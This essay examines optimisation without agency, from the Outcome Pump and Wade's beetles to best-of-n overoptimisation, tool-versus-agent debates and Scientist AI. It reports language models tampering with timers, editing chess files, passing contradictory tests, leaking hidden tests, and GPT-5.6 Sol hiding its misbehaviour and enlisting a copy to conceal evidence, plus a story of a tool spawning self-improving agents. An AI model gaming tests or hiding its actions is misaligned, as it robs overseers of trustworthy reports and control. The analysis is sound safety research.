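A simpler reason to doubt that testing would make the Pump safe is that testers could learn to get thousands of balls out of boxes without learning much about fires, because a box has no gas main that could explode. The Pump would also destroy most of the evidence they needed. In Yudkowsky's story, users can't remember pressing the Regret Button, because pressing it resets time. Testers would remember the tests that succeeded and those whose failures they missed or couldn't undo, but not the mistakes that the button had corrected. To learn from those mistakes, they would have to disable the button and accept the results.

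The objection is stronger for slower machines whose failures people can see and survive. Wiener's factory owner might go bankrupt, but the next owner would know to limit the number of bottles.

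## Design features that lead to unexpected results

Wiener's bottle factory was hypothetical, but biologists and engineers have run many real selection processes with unexpected results. Some had no mind, while others were AI systems that could explain in plain English what their users wanted. Comparing them helps to show which design features cause surprises, and whether agency is one of them.

### A target that stands in for something else

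Yudkowsky's remark about cannibalism refers to experiments on flour beetles by the biologist Michael Wade. For *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) set up 48 groups of 16 beetles and left them to breed for 37 days. He then counted the adults and founded the next round of groups with beetles from the smallest groups. In a second series he chose the largest groups, and in a control series he did not select among groups. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

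Wade selected groups of beetles by their headcount on day 37. A group can reach a low count by breeding less, as some biologists had expected, or by laying plenty of eggs and eating most of them, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two. Selection within each group favours eating eggs, because a beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs gets a meal and removes competitors of its own young, whereas one that lays fewer eggs just leaves fewer descendants. Even in the control series, the average group shrank from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals. Cannibalism was therefore probably the easier route before he selected any groups.

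Yudkowsky's account simplifies the experiment. Wade's follow-up tests suggested that egg-laying, speed of development, body weight and cannibalism all contributed to the differences between the series, so there may have been some restraint as well. Yudkowsky also writes that the beetles ate immature females in particular, but Wade's summary doesn't mention this, and Binghamton University's report on a later review that Wade co-wrote refers to cannibalism of eggs. A forum reply, *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, fairly points out that the groups did end up small, and that how they did so doesn't matter if the aim was to stop them from exhausting their food.

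Software can go wrong in the same way. "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories about programs that evolve solutions by random variation and selection. One such program, GenProg, repairs faulty software by trying changes and keeping the versions that pass a set of tests. Given a broken sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another case, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in a file. GenProg produced a version that deleted the file and output nothing, so the two matched.

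Neither the beetles nor GenProg knew what people wanted, and a machine that counted beetles could have done Wade's part of the work. A stand-in target can therefore produce unexpected results without agency.

### A wide range of possible solutions

Results can be surprising even when the target is right. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit on a chip that a computer could rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using a square of 100 cells. Each arrangement of the cells took 1,800 bits to describe, so there were 2^1800, or about 10^542, possible arrangements. The computer tested 50 at a time on the real chip and bred the next 50 from the most successful. After about 5,000 generations, it had tested only about 250,000 arrangements but had found a circuit that worked almost perfectly.

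Thompson deliberately left out the clock that an engineer would normally include to time the signals, and he dropped the usual rules of digital design, because he wanted to see what evolution would do without them. The final circuit needed fewer than half of the cells. A few of these had no connection that could carry a signal to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They presumably affected their neighbours through some physical property of the chip that digital designers try to ignore. The circuit also performed worse on another part of the same chip, and at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved.

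Thompson got the result he wanted, but it depended on conditions he hadn't specified. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a similar experience in 2002 when they tried to evolve a circuit that generated a steady oscillation. One of their circuits had become a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. It would have failed in a room without computers, though it would have passed every test in that laboratory.

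Changing the target to rule out one unwanted solution may only lead to another, as it does for the user of the Outcome Pump. Lehman and colleagues report that Peter Krčah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first rewarded the height of a creature's centre of gravity and got tall creatures that stood still. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. This produced a creature shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

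A wide range of designs also makes it harder for a test to separate good solutions from bad ones. Suppose a test passes every good design and one bad design in a thousand. If it examines 100 familiar designs, of which ten are good, it will usually pass only the ten good ones. If the range grows to include a million unfamiliar designs, all of them bad, the test will also pass about 1,000 of those. Then 99% of the designs that pass are bad, even though the test is as accurate as before.

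The test may also become less accurate when the range of options is wider. Anna Salamon, a writer on rationality and AI risk, pointed out in 2007 that judgements which work well among familiar options may fail among unfamiliar ones. People learned to judge rescues by seeing firefighters and ladders, and nobody has had to compare these with every other way a body can leave a building. In practice, though, a wider range usually also contains new good solutions, such as Thompson's circuit.

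Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove that a large enough range makes disaster likely. In their model, a designer gives a very capable system a fixed score for outcomes, and the system does whatever leads to the highest expected score. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences the score has to contain for the result to be acceptable. In their simplest case, where each outcome is either safe or unsafe, the answer in bits is at least

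(1 ÷ a) × [v × log2(v/q) + (1 − v) × log2((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here q is the fraction of outcomes that are safe, v is the chance of safety that the designer wants, and a is the chance that a given outcome will be attainable. If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a 90% chance of safety, the part in square brackets is 5.5 bits. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the score needs at least 5.5 million bits. The 5.5 bits are multiplied by a million because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, and so has to cover all of them.

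Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can patch any one failure after noticing it. They describe a program managing an electricity grid that must minimise power cuts while passing safety simulations. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing. A designer could easily write a rule against either change, but there are far too many possible failures to list.

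The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that an explosion is bad gives no information about whether a fall from a window is bad. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. Human values are much more regular. Somebody who knows that the woman must survive can rule out the explosion, the fall and thousands of other deaths at once, so real designers probably need far fewer bits than the theorem requires.

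Their model also predicts that random behaviour is harmless and that the disasters require a very competent system, meaning one that knows enough about its surroundings to bring about extreme outcomes. Most real machines would need a world model for this, but evolution produced Thompson's circuit without one.

### How strongly the process selects

Best-of-n sampling is a real process that resembles the Outcome Pump. A language model writes n answers to the same question, another program scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. The scoring program is usually a reward model, which developers train on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Like the Pump, best-of-n sampling does not steer an attempt while it is under way, but it makes a fixed number of attempts instead of repeating events until an outcome passes.

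To see how far this shifts the answers from the base distribution, let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. Picking the best of n makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. With n = 4, the top answer becomes four times as likely and an average one, with u = 0.5, becomes half as likely. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this factor over the answers that win, and it comes to

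ln n − (n − 1)/n

Divergence is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The best of 4 answers has a divergence of 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, and the best of 1,000 has 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, even the best of 60,000 reaches only 10 nats. No answer can become more than n times as likely, which is the same kind of limit a quantilizer has.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this selection affects the quality of the answers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then picked answers with a small model and checked them with the large one. As n grew, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. They call this overoptimisation.

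If d is the square root of the divergence, the large model's score for best-of-n follows

score = d × (α − β × d)

where α is the initial benefit of selection and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 1/4, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or the best of about 150 answers. All the benefit has gone at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

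They also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself towards higher scores. It required much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and more divergence before the answers got worse. Divergence is therefore useful for comparing weaker and stronger versions of one method, but not for comparing different methods.

The true score falls instead of levelling off, and the reason isn't obvious. Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, stronger selection would always improve the answers, though by less than the small model's scores rose. The errors must therefore depend on quality or follow a different distribution.

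One possibility is that a few errors are enormous. Suppose a score is accurate except that one answer in 10,000 gets a huge bonus for no good reason. Quality follows a bell curve, and we measure it in standard deviations from the average. If we keep only the answers that score above some pass mark, the results are

| Pass mark | Share of passing answers that got the bonus | Average quality of passing answers |
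|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Raising the pass mark from 2 to 3 improves the average quality of the answers, but raising it to 5 brings the average almost back to where it started, because excellent answers are much rarer than undeserved bonuses.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If quality is independent of the errors and has a thinner tail, selecting answers with higher and higher scores eventually gives answers no better than average. If the errors have thin enough tails, the same selection can raise quality without limit. Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising divergence from the original model, but this may not help with heavy-tailed errors, because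 a tiny divergence is enough to produce an enormous average score.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but the best scored only slightly above ordinary answers and were extremely improbable. So although huge errors could ruin a selection process, they probably do not explain why the answers got worse in the earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that in practice errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. For instance, a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers will make its biggest mistakes on long ones.

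Dropping the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The models' answers still became worse after too much training, even with a correction for answer length. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

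More recent work relates the safe amount of selection to the amount of human judgement behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the improvement can be at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread in the true quality of the answers, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Suppose p is one in a thousand and M is 300,000. The second quantity is then 6.4, so the limit on the improvement is 3.6σ, and it stops rising once K reaches 6.4 nats, or the best of about 1,600 answers. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.7σ.

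To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained much smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. As they had predicted, the best improvement they could get grew very slowly with the amount of data. In their main experiment, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation, but ln M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a program as the judge, and they have yet to test the formula with people.

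Marklund and colleagues prove a result that fits this pattern and call it Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, a score that contains very little information about what the designer wants can still lead to better results than no score, provided the system optimises it only weakly.

The selector in best-of-n is a few lines of code that sort a list, yet the answers get worse when n is too large. Strong selection can therefore produce unexpected results even when the selector is not an agent, although the language model that writes the answers may be more like one.

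### Feedback that the process can influence

The Regret Button fails because it treats silence as approval, even when the user is dead or unconscious.

A reader called quinesie proposed an "Outcome Pump 2.0" that resets time unless somebody presses an "Accept Outcome" button within a set period, so it also resets futures in which the user is killed. In the earlier example, an explosion had a one in 100,000 chance of getting the woman out and a rescue had one in ten million. The new button raises the chance of a rescue from 50% with the Regret Button to 99.9%, assuming that the scanners still check that she is outside, a satisfied user nearly always presses "Accept", and something else presses it by accident in one future in 100,000.

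Other readers quickly objected that the new Pump selects futures in which the button goes down, whatever the reason. The building might collapse on the user and drop a brick on the button. Accidents like this are more likely during a disaster. If one explosion in a hundred throws something onto the button, the chance of a rescue falls back to 50%.

Another commenter proposes a password to deal with the brick. The reset again happens by default, unless a satisfied user enters the password. Eight random letters have about 200 billion possible combinations, so falling debris is very unlikely to type the right one. This is much better than the Regret Button, because the user must be alive and conscious for the future to continue. But it proves only that somebody entered the password. If, after one explosion in a hundred, the user wrongly believes that the woman has survived, the chance of a rescue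 is again 50%. The user might also enter the password under threat, or write it down where somebody else finds it.

Another problem is that the Pump could be destroyed. One reader asked what would happen in a future where the user was killed and the machine wrecked. quinesie replied that the user would be fine if time reset by default and only a message from the future could prevent it. In Yudkowsky's design, however, time continues when the machine breaks.

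quinesie was really interested in AI. The equivalent system would simulate the results of a plan, show them to people, and carry out the plan only if they accepted it. If it never found a good plan, it would just keep making silly suggestions until somebody switched it off. Another reader worried that such a machine might turn everybody into happy idiots who press "Accept" all day. quinesie acknowledged that "the button goes down" now means that people have been persuaded, but thought the risk of their being talked into something bad could be ignored, because the machine has no motives.

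A process can select persuasive plans without any motive to persuade. If reviewers accept one bad plan in 5,000 and a machine shows them 10,000 bad plans, they have an 86% chance of accepting at least one. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind saw something similar in 2017, when they trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people which of two short videos looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. Training had strengthened whatever movements people approved of, and nothing in the hand needed to represent the people watching. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

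Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs, wanted to remove any mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents. He paused each mutant and tested it in a separate environment. Eventually, the programs stopped copying themselves during the test and resumed afterwards, because they responded to inputs that appeared only in the test. Only the programs that happened to react this way had survived, though an observer could easily have called their behaviour deceit.

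Agency matters more when a device can influence its judges than when it pursues a stand-in target. A mindless process can find a way to influence its judges only by accident, which takes many attempts and gives people a chance to notice. A system with a model of its judges could use that model to look for an argument that would fool them before presenting any, so it might need only one attempt.

### Knowing what the user intended

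Today's language models can usually explain what a request means, so we can use them to test Jiro's claim that a machine intelligent enough to plan would also do what the user meant. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the timer when asked to make a program run faster. The model cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user intended this kind of behaviour, and it answered no each time.

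A more ambiguous case is a chess experiment that Palisade Research, another testing group, published in 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview had to beat a much stronger program, and it sometimes edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. Its written reasoning included the point that the task was to win and didn't necessarily require a fair game, so one could argue that the instructions were at fault.

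Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini removed most of this ambiguity later in 2025 with ImpossibleBench. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Stricter prompts reduced such cheating considerably, so knowledge of the user's intention does make a difference when the prompt emphasises it.

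Cheating has since become common enough to spoil measurements. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

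The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

- as failures, which is its usual method: about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours
- as successes: more than 270 hours
- left out altogether: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest close to seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three as reliable. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and METR notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the report, though METR writes that this review didn't change its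 conclusions.

These results count against Jiro's claim and fit Bensinger's reply that a machine can know what people mean without acting on it. They don't explain why the models cheat. Developers train them heavily on tasks with automatic tests, which rewards anything that passes, including tricks the developers fail to notice. This training might give a model a set of habits, much like those of Ofria's programs, or something closer to a goal of getting high scores. The two explanations predict different behaviour in a new kind of test, because a habit might not work there but a goal could lead the model to find another trick.

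### Whether agents surprised their makers more

Counting reported surprises won't show which design features lead to them. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for their strangest stories, so their collection leaves out experiments that went as planned. METR examined a model's runs for cheating, and its choice of tasks affects how much cheating it found. Nobody has given a beetle population, an evolving circuit and a language model the same task, so their rates of unexpected results can't be compared directly.

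The mindless processes could surprise people, in one respect more than Sol did, because Thompson had trouble explaining how his circuit worked even with the complete design in front of him. Sol's methods were easier to understand, since a person who wanted to pass a test without doing the work might have tried the same things. The intentional stance is useful in Sol's case because "it is trying to pass the test" is a good guide to where a tester should look, whereas no such description would have led Thompson to the disconnected cells.

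Language models also need far fewer attempts. Wade's beetles took several rounds of selection to change, and Thompson's circuit took thousands of generations. GenProg generated and discarded many versions before one deleted the answers. Sol had an enormous amount of training, but it could find a weakness in an unfamiliar test within a single run. We should expect this of a system that can predict the results of its actions and compare alternatives.

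The other difference is what happens after people notice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model tried to hide what it had done. METR also mentions incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI would probably have noticed anything worse. But it adds that it may become more worried if later models appear to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's programs came to pass his test in a similar way, but only by evolving over many generations, and they couldn't read about his next test.

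## Whether removing agency makes a powerful optimiser safe

If a system like Sol is hard to control because it acts on its own, developers could have it only find solutions and let people carry them out. Researchers have argued about this idea since at least 2012. Its critics think a strong enough search for solutions is dangerous no matter who carries them out.

### Tools that leave the acting to people

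Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which he compares two programs, an agent and a tool. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it to a person, along with its likely effects and other actions that score well.

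Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program isn't designed to maximise anything by getting people to follow its routes, so it has no incentive to trick them into accepting one. Karnofsky thought that almost all software could run this way, since programmers can usually separate the step that scores actions from the step that carries them out. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it. He expected a very intelligent tool to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and thought it might help people design safe agents.

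In his reply that June, Yudkowsky accepted that such a tool might turn out to be the best option, but he thought that "show the user a plan" hid most of the difficulty. No program can check every possible action, so a planner for open-ended problems needs ways of deciding which actions to consider, and these affect what it finds. It may also have to invent new methods. People had to write new programs to prove that any Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves, and a planner that outdid them would have to do the same.

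Explaining the result is a further problem. Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but the full explanation was a tree of possible games too large for anyone to read. If programmers require plans that the user will understand, they have to define understanding in a form the machine can measure. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner tells the patient he will certainly die soon, and the patient ends his life. This meets the request by removing the disease at no cost, and it also makes the prediction true.

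Yudkowsky also disputed that most software gives advice. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders in microseconds.

### Scoring a plan and scoring its presentation

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. An agent might kill everybody, whereas a tool would list that plan alongside curing all diseases, and people would choose the cure. But a real plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician. People couldn't tell where these steps led, so they would depend on the tool's summary.

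Whether the summary is likely to mislead them depends on what the tool scores. It could score each plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, or by what would happen if the tool displayed it. To get the second score, multiply the first by the chance that people accept the plan. With some invented figures, the results are

| Plan and description | Score if people carry it out | Chance that they accept it | Score for displaying it |
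|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everybody, with an honest description | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Cure all diseases, with an honest description | 90 | 90% | 81 |
| Kill everybody, with a description of a cure | 100 | 95% | 95 |

A tool that uses the first score gives its top rank to a plainly described plan to kill everybody. People reject the plan and learn that they specified the goal badly. A tool that uses the second score gives its top rank to the disguised version of that plan, although it has no more intent to deceive than the first tool.

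Armstrong mostly has the second kind of score in mind. An agent could begin a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on, but people following a tool's instructions would stop after the first few deaths. The plan would fail, so the tool wouldn't propose it. He concludes that the tool would propose only plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late.

A commenter objected that Karnofsky's tool only reports which plans score highest, regardless of how people respond. This is a good answer for a tool that uses the first score. Designers can choose to build such a tool, but they may find it hard to keep to that choice. A plan that needs a city council's approval is useless if the council will refuse, so a helpful planner has to predict how people will react. And if developers train a planner on users' ratings, they reward it for how people respond to its plans, whatever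 the original score was.

### The argument that the danger is in the plans

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about what makes a planner dangerous, Ngo suggested a system that makes much better plans than people but only writes them down. Yudkowsky asked why that would be safer. If a superintelligence designs a tiny machine encoded in DNA, it makes no obvious difference whether the superintelligence sends the sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

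He had often asked people to picture a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes as many paperclips as possible, as a malfunctioning time machine with no mind. It outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips. If releasing machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, not about anybody's motives. A strong enough search for ways to make paperclips will find it, just as it will find that shutting down the factory reduces production.

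This time machine maximises, whereas the Outcome Pump conditions on success. Conditioning limits how much more likely any harm can become, but the limit gives little protection when success would otherwise be extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky was mainly discussing tasks of that sort, because he thinks whoever first builds a very powerful AI will have to use it for something drastic enough to stop others from building a dangerous one. His argument is strong for those tasks but weak for ordinary ones, such as planning a route to the shops.

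He made an exception for mathematics. He said that if a computer-checkable proof would save the world, he would immediately switch to working on that. A system might find the proof by combining many shallow patterns with a lot of search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Nobody would have to trust the system's summary either, because a computer could check the proof. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world.

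### Ngo's case for a difference

Ngo disputed that a planner and an agent were equally dangerous. He distinguished a system that plans for whatever situation we describe to it from one that is trying to achieve something in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the first kind was a coherent design and might be somewhat safer. But he added that if we describe the real world to it, it becomes the dangerous planner without any change to the system itself.

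Ngo then suggested training the planner to convey only the broad details of its plans. This could help considerably. A firefighter told to "use the back stairs" still decides whether the stairs look safe, and a trap that relies on exact details wouldn't work if the instructions left them out. However, some tasks, such as making a protein from a DNA sequence, can't be done without the exact details.

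He also expected that a system could reason very well over a few hours and still lose track of what it was doing over a month, because long-term memory is a separate skill that its developers don't have to train. Yudkowsky thought limiting a system's attention span was a sensible but unreliable precaution. He cited Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of around 380 tokens (short pieces of text) that could then use about 4,000. Later models can work for much longer, but developers have trained them on long tasks, so their progress doesn't show whether the skill would have appeared without that training.

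Another of Ngo's questions drew on Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. A selection process compares complete candidates and keeps one, as the Outcome Pump does with futures. A control process has to steer events as they unfold, like a footballer dribbling a ball. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of going as predicted. The chance that the whole plan works is

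0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If somebody can notice a failure and try that step once more, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance that all 20 steps succeed rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. A planner could write instructions for every failure in advance, but if each step can go two ways, there are about a million possible sequences. A written plan is therefore a much weaker way to achieve something complicated than acting and watching what happens.

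People who follow a plan usually make these corrections themselves, and they can decide to stop. Much of this protection disappears if they consult the tool after every step and do whatever it recommends. The people and the tool together then behave like an agent, even though the tool is still only answering questions.

### How a system without goals could start an agent

Armstrong noticed that one of the easiest ways for a tool to achieve almost any goal would be to recommend using a superintelligent AI, since the tool's owners already have one. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) turned a similar idea into a detailed story.

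The system in the story is a language model with better intuition than any human, but its designer has good reasons to think it harmless. It has learned to predict text and answer questions. It has no wants, no memory between answers, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. It doesn't know where it is running or who is using it.

The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. The model replies with a short program that does three things:

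1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. It asks the model, separately for each idea, to write code that puts the idea into practice.
3. It runs all the code.

To write this answer, the model only has to use two facts, that language models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips. It doesn't need a secret plan, because training has made it good at finding answers that work, as this one does.

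The user in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened otherwise. The program might crash, send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders. But one copy of the model might notice that the copies were badly coordinated and suggest measuring the time left, which would require writing a new version of the program that had started it. Later copies could improve that version, spread it to other computers and store their results in a shared database. Eventually the best-organised group of programs would shut down the rest. The programs around the model would by then remember, plan and compete, although the model itself would be no cleverer than before.

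Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from "optimality", meaning that the model is very good at finding things that work, and that agents are only the most accessible way for this to do damage. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest getting another model to do the same. If the user wants only advice about running a factory, the model may help invent a technology that somebody else could use to kill everyone.

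The early steps are more plausible than the later ones. Programmers have since found that they need very little code to turn a language model into an agent. In 2023 one of them released Auto-GPT, which repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next action and carried it out. It often got stuck, and agents became far more reliable only when the models improved. The program in the story has a similar weakness. As printed, it misspells the name of the variable that holds each idea, so it would ask the model to implement a suggestion without specifying which one. Veedrac accepts that small errors could stop the process, but the story isn't evidence of how likely that is.

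One reader pointed out that most highly optimised results are harmless. A very precise measurement of a piece of wood is just a number on paper, even if getting it might require dangerous equipment. Veedrac answered that the number is safe because it can vary in so few ways. The shortest program that would get somebody to make the measurement could be dangerous, because programs can do almost anything. A designer who wants a safe optimiser should therefore worry about what its outputs can do as well as how good they are.

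Another reader objected that the post treats planning as finished before execution begins, whereas an agent has to keep thinking while it acts. Veedrac replied that the model in the story produces its outputs one step at a time, and that being able to think of a good next step still isn't the same as taking it. This is true, but the reader's point explains why the program in the story has to keep querying the model, since even a very good single answer would not have been enough.

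### Optimisers that produce optimisers

Yudkowsky's remark in 2007 that a strong enough Outcome Pump could bring stronger ones into existence makes the same connection without a language model. We can work out when it would apply. Let q be the chance, in a single run, that a stronger optimiser appears, s the chance that it then fulfils the request, and d the chance that the request comes true in some other way. Among the futures that meet the request, the share that involve a stronger optimiser is

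(q × s) ÷ (q × s + d)

Suppose q is one in a billion and s is a half. If the mother has a 2% chance of rescue without a new optimiser, one is responsible in about one successful future in 40 million. That share rises to 0.5% if her chance is one in ten million, and to 99.8% if it is one in a trillion. New optimisers therefore account for many of the successful futures only when any other rescue is extremely unlikely. Even then, a Pump that breaks once in a billion runs would be twice as likely to break before a new optimiser rescued her.

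A language model can reach the same kind of solution much more easily. Its base distribution comes from human-written text, including many programs that start other programs. For a suitable question, q may be large enough that even modest selection for useful answers favours a script that calls an AI. Yudkowsky's remark therefore applies better to systems whose surroundings already contain optimisers than to a Pump outside a burning building.

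### Scientist AI

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned the habit of picturing very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services that each do a limited job. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues developed a more specific alternative, called Scientist AI, in "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025). Its job is to explain observations and estimate probabilities, and it has no lasting goals and no ability to act beyond giving answers.

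The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = sum of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose a rescue robot proposes breaking a window in the burning building. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the fire already has plenty of air, so breaking the window has a 1% chance of hurting somebody. The other is that the fire is starved of air, and a sudden supply has a 60% chance of causing an explosion that does. The total risk is

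0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9%

A system that relied on the likelier theory would report a risk of only 1%. Bengio and colleagues want to use these estimates as a guardrail that would block an AI agent's action if the action's estimated risk was above some limit. With a limit of 5%, the robot would have to leave the window alone.

A Scientist AI would learn in a way meant to separate prediction from the pursuit of goals. Today's language models learn to imitate people and then to give answers that people like, and both stages could teach them human aims or a habit of pleasing the user. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as something to explain. If a politician writes that a policy will work, the system should try to explain why somebody would write that, rather than just learn to say the same. Bengio and colleagues also argue that, given the data and the starting probabilities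 of the theories, each question has only one correct set of probabilities. More training should bring the system closer to that set, leaving it no room to choose answers that serve another purpose.

A network with limited training could give nearly correct answers to every question its developers tried and still have learned something other than what they intended. Predictions can also affect what they predict. If the system announces that a bank has a 2% chance of failing, depositors stay calm, and if it announces 95%, they withdraw their money. Either figure would be about right, so accuracy alone doesn't favour the harmless answer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, warns more generally that a question-answering system could find questions easier to answer after changing or simplifying the world. For similar systems, Armstrong has proposed asking what would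 happen if nobody ever saw the answer. The published figure may then be slightly wrong, but the system can't gain accuracy by influencing anybody.

A Scientist AI could still help to produce dangerous plans. Somebody could use it as the planner that Yudkowsky describes by asking it to estimate the chance of success for a million different plans, then picking the best. Bengio and colleagues recognise that people could build an agent out of it. Users could also ask it about harm and reject plans that seem too dangerous, but picking the best of the rest will tend to select plans whose harm it has underestimated. The guardrail has a similar weakness, since an agent that proposes enough actions may find one that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. The guardrail also works only if one of the theories it considers is close to the truth, so if nobody had thought of the starved fire, the robot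 would have broken the window.

Branwen's main objection to tools is economic. Agents should learn faster because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run, and companies that let them act will beat companies that wait for a person's approval. The guardrail partly answers this objection, because a company could keep its agents and pay only for the extra checks. In 2012, Karnofsky replied to a similar argument that if people build dangerous agents out of greed, the remedy is to stop those people.

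Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that its work had made him much more optimistic, but a founder's optimism is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a Scientist AI that matched ordinary language models on difficult scientific questions and gave the same answers even when changing them would benefit it.

### What an agent adds

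An agent, unlike a one-off optimiser, can keep pursuing its goal after one attempt, correct its course when something fails, and resist people who try to stop it. The Outcome Pump has an odd version of each of these abilities.

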